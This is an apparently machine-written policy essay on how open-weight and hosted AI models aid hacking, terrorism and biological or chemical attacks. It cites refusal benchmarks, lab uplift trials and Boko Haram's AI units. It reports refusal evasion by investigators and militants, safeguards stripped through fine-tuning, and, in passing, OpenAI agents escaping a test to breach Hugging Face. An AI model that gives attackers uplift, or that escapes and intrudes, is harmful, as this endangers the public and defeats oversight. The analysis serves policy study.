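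The exposed servers give a somewhat fairer picture. Investigators recovered session logs and settings along with the stolen data, so they would probably have seen signs of downloaded models if the hackers had been running them. They mostly found hosted services. This is evidence that careless hackers in 2026 preferred hosted models to running their own. It is much weaker evidence about careful hackers, who don't leave their files on a public server.

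Victims often can't identify the model. After AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know whether they ran on a closed or an open-weight model. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a test. Researchers who study Chinese state-linked hackers have had the same difficulty, according to OODA Loop's *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*.

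Known cases can make crimes with closed models look more common than crimes with open ones when the reverse is true, because investigators may not detect both equally well. Suppose they discover 20% of crimes committed with closed models but only 1% of those committed with privately run open models. Ten known cases with closed models and one with an open model would then suggest about 50 crimes with closed models and 100 with open ones. If investigators discovered 20% of both kinds, the same cases would suggest 50 and 5. These rates are invented, and there are no good estimates of the real ones.

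A complete absence of cases would be just as hard to interpret. If criminals have committed n crimes with private models, and investigators discover each with probability d, the chance that they have found none is

(1 − d)^n

If the chance of detecting any one crime (d) is 1%, the chance of finding nothing is 90% if there have been 10 crimes and 37% if there have been 100. Finding nothing would then be weak evidence, favouring the smaller number by only about 2.5 to 1. With d at 10%, the chances are 35% and about 0.003%, and finding nothing would favour the smaller number by about 13,000 to 1.

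The lack of reports isn't evidence of a large hidden crime wave either. That would take something else, such as seized computers containing models with their safeguards removed, or a rise in crime that known tools can't explain. Hacking victims usually notice eventually that their files are locked or their data is for sale, even if they never learn which model the criminals used. A very large increase in attacks would therefore be hard to hide, but a modest one could easily go unnoticed among the attacks that would have happened anyway.

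## Does it change what terrorist and armed groups can do?

AI models already help some terrorist and armed groups plan attacks, use captured weapons, translate text and produce propaganda. So far they seem to make these groups somewhat faster and more competent at things they already did, and there is little evidence that they have made attacks deadlier. As with ordinary crime, most documented cases involve company-hosted chatbots. Published weights therefore matter mainly for what these groups might do in the future.

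### What models will tell an attacker

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the first run of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The London non-profit put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models, four closed and 23 with open weights. Two of the open-weight models had been modified to remove their refusals. The questions covered 26 of about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism. The testers asked each question once, in English, and didn't try again after a refusal. In some prompts they stated a wish to cause harm, in some they gave no purpose, and in others they claimed to be researchers.

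The testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. They then graded the difference between those results and the model's answer to see whether the answer gave an attacker anything extra. By their definition, a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

| Result (categories overlap) | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | 57% |
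| Refusal followed by the answer anyway | 15% |
| Usable uplift beyond a web search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by the two stripped models | 89% and 100% |

The technical content of the requests was the same whether the user claimed to be a terrorist or a researcher, so many models were reacting mainly to the stated purpose, which is easy to fake. The models also refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms.

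Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Models stripped of their safeguards and two models from Mistral ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. That comparison is weak because the sample included only four closed models, and an open model's good score no longer applies once someone removes its safeguards.

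The benchmark tests only the models' answers, and a person who gets a useful answer still has to understand it, find materials, avoid arrest and go through with the plan. The averages also depend on which questions and models the testers picked, so they don't mean that a third of would-be attackers get help. But real users can rephrase a question and ask again, which the test didn't allow.

Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, kept asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for attack plans. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes how they obtained plans from all four, two for bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Every service at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past all of these measures with common techniques. Claude's good ranking on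 the benchmark evidently didn't protect it against a persistent user. The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

*Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (The Star, 2026) reports that when researchers from CNN and the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-old boys, eight of ten chatbots assisted them in more than half of their responses.

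GAO found that each service put together a plan in under 12 hours, work that would otherwise take weeks or months, although the information wasn't new. Speed matters to plotters because every extra day is another chance to be caught. Suppose the police have a 1% chance of discovering a plot on any given day. A plot that takes 60 days then has a 55% chance of escaping notice, compared with 90% for one that takes 10 days. The real gain would be smaller, since research is only part of the preparation. It could also disappear if the chatbot's provider reported the user, a risk that someone running a model privately doesn't face.

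Some attackers take only days to plan anyway, as Zhang's American cases show. A chatbot wouldn't save them much time, but it might give them a better plan than they would have made in a hurry.

### The count of real cases

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of publicly known cases in which someone used AI as an "operational assistant" for violence. It counts mass violence of any kind as well as terrorism and extremism, so it could cover a school shooting with no political aim, but it wouldn't cover propaganda alone. By July 2026 the tracker held more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

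A link doesn't mean that AI caused the deaths. The tracker presumably counts the victims of a gunman who consulted a chatbot, even if he would have killed the same people without it. Like the public record of hacking, it probably misses many attackers who used a private model.

For scale, the *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths from terrorism and 2,944 attacks in its latest year. The tracker's total, which covers more than one year, is about 1.3% of that. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a sharp rise in AI use, yet the index recorded a 28% fall in deaths. This is weak evidence against a large early effect, because most terrorism deaths happen in a few insurgencies, and even a big change among lone attackers in Europe or America would barely affect the total.

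### Why many researchers expect modest change

Terrorists have usually preferred cheap, familiar tools. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed its bombs with a Swiss gadget made to remind motorists that their parking was about to expire. Researchers use the word "affordance" for something a tool allows a person to do, whether or not its maker intended it. On this view, terrorists are good at finding new uses for ordinary objects and rarely work with the most advanced technology.

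CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* gives the reasons for this caution. In it, Daniel Byman of the Washington think tank and V. S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, point out that a failed experiment can kill the bomb-maker, expose the network or embarrass the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks over the past decade, and they work well enough. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with a modest rise in the competence of lower-level attackers. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and a chatbot can help with only some of these problems.

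Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, reach a similar view of the Islamic State. They use Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent groups adopt technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple, concealable and available off the shelf. They think AI makes the worst cases more severe, but makes the likelier ones, such as propaganda and planning, only moderately more severe. They add that small efficiency gains can build up into large effects.

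Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of the sceptics' argument about cheap and simple tools but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is close to an ideal terrorist technology by the sceptics' own criteria, because it is accessible, cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect. There is also no account to close and no provider to keep a log.

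Hadley is right about small models, but he has a stripped frontier model in mind, and few groups could afford to run one privately. His reply explains why terrorists might adopt such a model but doesn't show how much it would help them. Even if groups take up AI faster than the sceptics expect, the sceptics could still be right that it won't transform what those groups do.

Some Islamic State supporters have noticed that locally run models offer privacy. Broekaert and Clarke found a user of the group's chat server recommending them because nobody could report the questions to "the feds". Another had used one to write code and called it flawless. But people still use the big services because they are convenient. DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, a counter-extremism organisation (not the Chinese AI developer), saw extremists on Telegram swapping prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT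 subscriptions.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The best evidence against the view that armed groups are slow to adopt AI comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, one of which is aligned with the Islamic State. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings. Both factions had set up specialist units to query AI systems, turn the answers into advice and train commanders. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed their questions up the chain of command.

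Foreign jihadists had come to the camps with laptops to teach selected commanders, including how to get round AI models' refusals. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The units managed paid subscriptions on several AI services, and when a company blocked an account they moved to another. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, had earlier described African groups' use of AI as emerging "with little sophistication".

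Former members said they had asked AI about explosives, battlefield tactics and what had gone wrong in earlier attacks. One told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you", whereas AI gives accuracy, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Sceptics argue that groups avoid new methods because experiments are dangerous. If so, AI advice that reduces the number of failed experiments should make them less cautious.

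It is harder to tell how much the advice improved their attacks. Juelich didn't measure the gain, and she doesn't claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. One fighter recalled that the group had sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that 20 men could sometimes be enough. The commanders might have learned this from the losses alone. The accounts also come from former members looking back, and some may credit AI with improvements that had other causes.

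The chatbots they named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. All are available as hosted services, so the study shows organised terrorist use of AI but doesn't show that published weights made it possible. With a model stripped of its safeguards on one of their laptops, the units wouldn't have needed subscriptions, spare accounts or lessons in getting round refusals. They could also have worked offline, which is useful in a remote camp, but the model would have been weaker.

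The units may also preserve knowledge that a group would otherwise lose. Broekaert and Clarke write that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017 because so many of its engineers had been killed. A model can help a successor understand what an engineer left behind, though it can't replace the engineer's practical experience.

### Conventional attacks

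Most attackers use guns, bombs and vehicles, so AI help with such attacks could kill many people even if no group ever builds a biological or chemical weapon. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that AI companies have neglected this danger. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing (5 deaths, by his count) with the Oklahoma City bombing (168), and the San Bernardino shooting (14) with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris (130). He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can assist with.

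These comparisons probably overstate what a model could add. The Oklahoma City bombers had military training. The San Bernardino attackers were a married couple, while the Paris attackers were several teams backed by an organisation in Syria. A chatbot can't recruit teams like these, though it can explain how to coordinate them.

Captured weapons are a more convincing example. Brobst imagines militants in Africa who seize a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate and use AI to translate the manual. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports a similar account from former Boko Haram members, who said fighters asked AI how to use newly seized weapons. Even a second-rate model can easily translate and explain a document, so restricting the best models would do little to prevent this.

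*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* rates it "likely or probable" that AI help with planning would increase both how often catastrophic attacks are attempted and how often those attempts succeed, but only a "realistic possibility" that it would make the attacks more severe. The paper expresses moderate confidence in these judgements and less confidence in those about AI that helps groups coordinate with one another.

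### Propaganda and recruitment

The Islamic State's first use of generative AI was for propaganda, and its supporters began making images with it in about 2023. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Broekaert and Clarke describe the argument that followed over whether a Muslim could use a tool trained on unbelievers' data. In later videos, supporters blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on creating lifelike beings.

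The group's Afghan branch declared in its magazine in June 2025 that using AI was a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The article's practical advice was mostly banal, and AI appears to have written at least part of the text.

AI makes it easy to translate a message and adapt it to different audiences, and open models are good enough for most of this work. Finding an audience is harder because platforms delete terrorist material, most people who see it reject it, and followers may distrust religious guidance from a machine. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI had increased the Islamic State's audience, its number of recruits or the violence it inspires, but they warn that even a handful of extra recruits could matter.

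AI could change recruitment more if it talked with potential recruits as well as writing propaganda. Recruiters have often spent weeks or months winning someone's trust, which limits how many people each can handle. A chatbot does not have this limit. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit The Future of Extremist Radicalisation Online* looks ahead to agents that plan their outreach, remember each person and coordinate with other agents. A group could build one on an open-weight model without any company's permission. It is unknown whether such an agent would persuade people as well as a human recruiter with a shared faith, friends and a place to meet.

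AI-written fraud could also bring in money. CSIS expects extremists to gain from it, though less than criminals who do nothing else.

### People who act alone

Boko Haram's factions had trainers, rules about access and experienced fighters who could test a chatbot's advice. An attacker who was radicalised alone may have nobody else to ask, so the same model can supply a larger share of what they know. Its replies may also encourage them. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, had talked to a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth.

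However, GNET regarded Chail's as the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping to radicalise someone towards political violence. It also listed several attacks and plots from 2025 in which people consulted AI, including the bombing of a fertility clinic in California and a stabbing at a school in Finland. Those people seem to have used AI for help with something they had already decided to do.

Lone attackers may also have no accomplice who could inform on them, so a provider's monitoring could matter most in their case, but it only helps if somebody acts on it. OpenAI flagged the attacker's conversations before the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but Broekaert and Clarke judge that it failed to respond appropriately. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, no company would have had conversations to flag.

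Giving up privacy harms an organisation less than a lone attacker, because an organisation can spread its questions over many accounts and people. It also has more to gain from a powerful model, because it has the fighters and weapons to act on good advice. Privately run models may therefore appeal most to lone attackers, even though organisations can more easily afford the hardware.

### Drones and openly available software

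Armed groups were using drones long before they had chatbots. The Islamic State built a drone programme without a state sponsor and used it to drop explosives, observe attacks and film propaganda. Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* reports that the group's West African branch tried to attack a Nigerian military base with four drones carrying grenades, its first use of drones for a direct attack. Mexican drug cartels have also dropped explosives from commercial drones. None of these uses requires AI, because a person can fly the drone.

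AI could help a drone navigate when jamming cuts the pilot's signal, or recognise a target by itself. Much of the software is already openly available, often written for uses such as search and rescue or traffic monitoring. The vision models are far smaller than Kimi or DeepSeek and can run on modest equipment. Keeping the weights of the largest language models private would therefore leave the main components available, though a language model could help a militia's programmer put them together.

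Researchers Niccola Milnes and Rida Lyammouri think JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, may already be using open-source AI to modify its drones. They base this on improvements in the drones' abilities. Broekaert and Clarke, who cite them, want more evidence before accepting it. Skilled recruits or modifications copied from other wars could also explain these improvements.

A terrorist group can make do with a worse targeting system than an army can. An army that hits the wrong target wastes an expensive weapon and may face political consequences, while a group that wants to kill civilians may not care much which ones it hits. For this reason, Fishman argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that less capable open models will be good enough for such groups. He expects attacks with AI-backed weapons, probably drones, within the next few years. He co-founded a company that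 sells safety services to AI developers and acknowledges this commercial interest.

The sceptics' argument applies here too. If a hand-flown drone already reaches its target, a group has little reason to spend months on an autonomous one. The incentive grows as more targets install jammers, so better defences may push armed groups towards AI.

### Whose choices could lead to a major attack

The Belfer Center's pre-mortem, by Juelich, Stephen Casper and others, imagines that the first major terrorist attack made possible by AI has already happened. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments over the life of a model could have contributed. It describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

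This way of dividing responsibility is useful for open-weight models because several parties handle a model before it reaches a terrorist. A developer decides whether to publish the weights and how thoroughly to test the model first. Hosting sites decide whether to carry copies stripped of safeguards, and inference providers decide whether to run them and for whom. Governments decide what developers must test. Tech Against Terrorism complains that official pre-release reviews concentrate on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and treat terrorism as secondary.

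The pre-mortem's predictions cover hacking and attacks with biological or chemical weapons. A bombing or shooting planned with a chatbot wouldn't test them, although most known cases are of that kind. The predictions are still valuable because they are specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike a forecast that AI will "empower" terrorists, which fits almost any outcome.

### A handful of people against a state

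Hadley argues that a few committed people with a laptop and a cryptocurrency wallet can now assemble capabilities that until recently required an intelligence service. That is roughly true of research from public sources, translation and media production. But a model doesn't provide an intelligence service's informers, intercepted calls, power to arrest people or decades of practice.

AI probably increases the state's advantage over small groups in surveillance. CSIS describes systems that transcribe phone calls, translate them and score them for signs of a threat, work that once needed large numbers of linguists. Small groups can't collect the calls that these systems analyse.

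The state's advantage is limited when plotters are rare, because most of the people it flags will be innocent. Suppose a government screens 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning attacks, with a system that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred suspects would be planning an attack. Police would need other evidence to tell them apart, and a plotter who had used a model run privately instead of asking an online chatbot or an accomplice would have left less of it.

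Open-weight AI narrows the gap between small armed groups and states most in planning and in striking undefended targets from a distance, where a group needs only an occasional success and the state has to protect everything. It helps much less with holding territory or sustaining a long campaign, which depend on fighters, money and local support. A rich state can lose people to a better-planned attack without losing control of any territory. But an army already struggling to defend its own bases, as in parts of Nigeria and the Sahel, could lose a town if the enemy's planning and drones improved modestly.

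## Could a small group cause mass casualties with such a model?

A group of complete beginners would probably fail to make a biological weapon, even with advice from a good model. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI did no better overall than novices with only the internet. But that trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a substantial gain. The evidence is also less reassuring about groups whose members already have some scientific training.

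### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered in any non-state group, but the programme failed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a rich organisation with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, about two dozen properties there and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, so the attackers were in effect a small group funded by a large one.

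CFR, an American think tank, cites a count of at least nine attempted biological attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, all of which failed. The cult then turned to sarin, a nerve agent. Its two attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, far short of the apocalypse it hoped to bring about.

Much of what we know about the reasons comes from former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed them for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a Center for a New American Security study. Danzig stressed the importance of hands-on skill. The head of the biological programme knew viruses, but the cult was trying to grow bacteria, and other microbes contaminated its cultures. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never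 had a harmful strain.

The cult was also badly organised. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the leader, Shoko Asahara. The cult sprayed one product around Tokyo even after it had failed to harm mice in a test.

Secrecy hindered the cult's weapons program. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because it feared police could trace the purchase. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land deal. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities.

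A model could have eased some of these difficulties by answering questions outside a specialist's own field and suggesting why a routine procedure had gone wrong. It might also have given Asahara a more honest assessment than his subordinates did, if he had asked. But it couldn't have supplied dangerous organisms, clean equipment or hands-on experience, and it wouldn't have removed the fear of arrest.

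Experts draw different lessons from Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes it as a sign that large-scale bioterrorism is much harder than many people claim. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, agrees that it is harder than people often suggest, and adds that the cult would have met further obstacles had it overcome the first ones. But he attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and a later group might make fewer mistakes. The cult also kept trying for years after its early failures.

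### Chemical weapons may be the nearer danger

Danzig thought chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones because people with suitable training can follow a recipe. The cult could also buy the equipment it needed on the open market. If he is right, written advice, which models are good at giving, helps a would-be chemical attacker more than a biological one.

Making the agent was only part of the problem, however. CFR reports that Aum could have produced thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, yet it killed 20 people. The harm from a chemical agent depends on how much the attackers can deliver, whereas an infectious disease can spread from one victim to the next. This is why researchers worry more about biological attacks, even though the chemical attacks are the ones that succeeded.

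Research has followed that concern, and Bengio and colleagues note that chemical risks have been tested relatively less than biological ones. I know of no chemical counterpart to the laboratory trial described next. This seems a serious gap, since Aum killed people with its chemical weapons, not its biological ones.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

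The tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a statement of each goal, but no instructions and no help from staff. They had to work out what to use from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all with their safety filters switched off. Assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

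The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Only nine people succeeded, so the main result is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The upper end would mean that AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

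Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. They also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, even though few of them finished.

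### Beginners at a computer

Trials on computer-based tasks have found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and programming problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific and programming experience, each worked under only one of these conditions.

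With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times, so most of their answers were still wrong. The headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

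| Test | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Computer: Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Computer: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Computer: long virology design task | 53.4% | 58.2% |

The task in the last row is an exception. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. They suspect that providing the paper turned the task from finding information into reading it. If so, the models helped on other tasks largely by finding the right information, and they would be less useful to someone who already had it. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

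Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. On the virology test, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI, so the comparison shows that a novice with a model can find good answers, not that the novice has become an expert.

Smaller studies, often with only eight to ten participants, had disagreed. Bengio and colleagues describe earlier trials that found little or no effect, and one by Anthropic in which AI substantially helped people with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon.

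### Why good answers don't always lead to good laboratory work

On the virology test, novices with AI help scored 27.7%, well below the 43.8% that OpenAI's o3 scored by itself. Experts also wrote the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner in a lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it properly and recognise a bad answer. An error at any of these steps can waste days.

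Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and the AI group was less confident in the eighth week than in the second that the models were helping.

According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), leaked questions and tuning to the test can inflate scores in biology, as they can in other fields.

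A later look at the records suggests that beginners' lack of hands-on skill does not fully explain the laboratory result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, examined the DNA assembly task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and the right method for joining them. A good model should have been able to do this part, because it required only analysis.

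In the AI group, 60 people ordered materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having ordered the right ones. But many had ordered several pieces, with the right ones among them. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The models had often given bad advice. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

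If all 60 had got the analysis right and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The figure would probably be lower, since those who chose correctly may have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. But they tested the models' advice, and nobody has yet shown that beginners who get the better advice succeed more often in the lab.

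### What this means for open-weight models

The laboratory trial used only closed models from mid-2025, but their filters were off, so participants were in much the same position as someone using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Open models lag closed ones by three to eight months, so anyone can now download a model at least as good overall as those in the trial. The trial is therefore better evidence about the open models of early 2026 than about today's.

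The gap in biology also looks small, at least on written tests. Zhang, whose taxonomy of attackers came up earlier, cites a test that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about troubleshooting and practical laboratory knowledge, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. (The test was part of a worst-case exercise in which OpenAI also tried to make the model more dangerous by fine-tuning it.)

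Meta took a narrower approach with Code World Model, another open-weight model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the model scored no higher than similar open models on biological and chemical tests, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase catastrophic risk. This is reasonable evidence about one release, but it can't show that the models used for comparison are safe.

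Keeping the models closed would have given little protection in the computer-based trial, where 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Several developers have since released closed models with stronger filters, because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. If those filters work, attackers will have more reason to use open-weight models with their safeguards removed, as with hacking.

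### Models built for biology

Other models work directly with biological data. Scientists use them to predict how proteins will behave or to design new ones, for example when searching for drugs. Researchers have also used one to design a whole virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues add that many AI designs don't work as intended, so someone still has to make and test them.

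Biological AI tools are widely available. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools was therefore both risky and open. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. A policy that covered only large chatbots would miss these biological tools.

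Refusals are also a poor guide to this danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites SPIKE-Bench, a test in which a language model's tendency to refuse barely predicted how risky its protein sequences were. A sequence is a string of letters, and judging what it might do requires a different kind of check from spotting an alarming sentence.

For now, specialised models probably help a trained scientist far more than a beginner, who wouldn't know what to ask for or how to test the result. This could change as general-purpose AI agents learn to operate these models for users who give instructions in an ordinary chat. There is little research on how much easier agents make the models to use.

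### Does hands-on skill still protect us?

People who doubt that a small group could cause mass casualties with such a model can point to Aum, and to the fact that only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks in a laboratory where everything worked. A real attempt would have been harder at almost every point, because those nine didn't have to obtain restricted materials, set up a laboratory or hide from the police. They also did the tasks separately, in simplified form, and never had to join them into one project.

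SecureBio's researchers take the opposite view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They argue that people use "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to put into words, for very different things. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to follow a long procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

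The trial gives them some support. Its designers expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves. But students and hobbyists mostly work with forgiving organisms and can ask for help openly, so their success doesn't show that a group could carry out a dangerous project in secret. The low completion rate for the full sequence also suggests that the later steps are much harder.

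Both sides could be right about different steps. Suppose an attack requires five independent steps and a group has a 20% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all five is about 0.03%. If a model doubles the chance at two of the steps, the overall chance rises fourfold, to about 0.13%. The group will still almost certainly fail, but a fourfold increase matters if many groups try. If one step is impossible, for example because the group can't get the materials, the overall chance stays at zero however good the model is.

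This makes me more worried about people with partly relevant training than about beginners. Aum's chief biologist could work in a laboratory but had trained in the wrong speciality, and a model is well suited to filling that kind of gap. The trials recruited novices, so we can learn little from them about people like him. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly empowers beginners or makes experts more efficient.

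### Experiments that would help

The most useful next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and add a third group that gets correct written instructions from an expert and no AI. If that group also fails, the obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, which better advice won't fix. If it does well while the AI group fails, the obstacle is bad advice, which will probably disappear as models improve. Another group could use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, to test directly how much access to such a model helps.

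Such a trial would need many more participants or easier tasks. With a 6.6% success rate in the internet group, each group would need about 320 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The original trial had about 76 per group. A separate trial of trained biologists working outside their speciality would also be useful, and it could be smaller because more of them would succeed.

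Developers are trying cheaper substitutes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. This covers more of the job than a list of questions does, but a simulation includes only the failures its designers thought of, and contamination and clumsiness are easy to leave out.

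Even the best trial will use harmless stand-ins, because weapons treaties and national laws restrict work on real weapons. If beginners still fail with good instructions and a stocked laboratory, that would be fairly strong evidence that they would fail at a harder task. Success would be more ambiguous, since a real attacker would also have to get the materials and avoid attention.

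## Can dangerous abilities be kept out of a published model?

Developers can only partly keep dangerous abilities out of a published model. They can leave a specialised subject out of the training data and publish a model with very little knowledge of it, and this gap survives much more tampering than a trained refusal does. In the small models that researchers have tested, however, someone with the right data could restore the missing knowledge for less than $100 of computing. Hacking ability is harder to remove than biological knowledge because so much of it is ordinary programming.

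### Declining to help and not knowing how

A model may give no help with a dangerous virus because it has learned a lot of virology but also learned to refuse such requests, or because it never learned the virology. Someone who downloads the first kind of model only has to change how it responds, but would have to teach the second kind the subject.

Language models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They learn to refuse requests in a much shorter phase afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of such late changes as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. More training can quickly remove the wrapper because the model has nothing new to learn.

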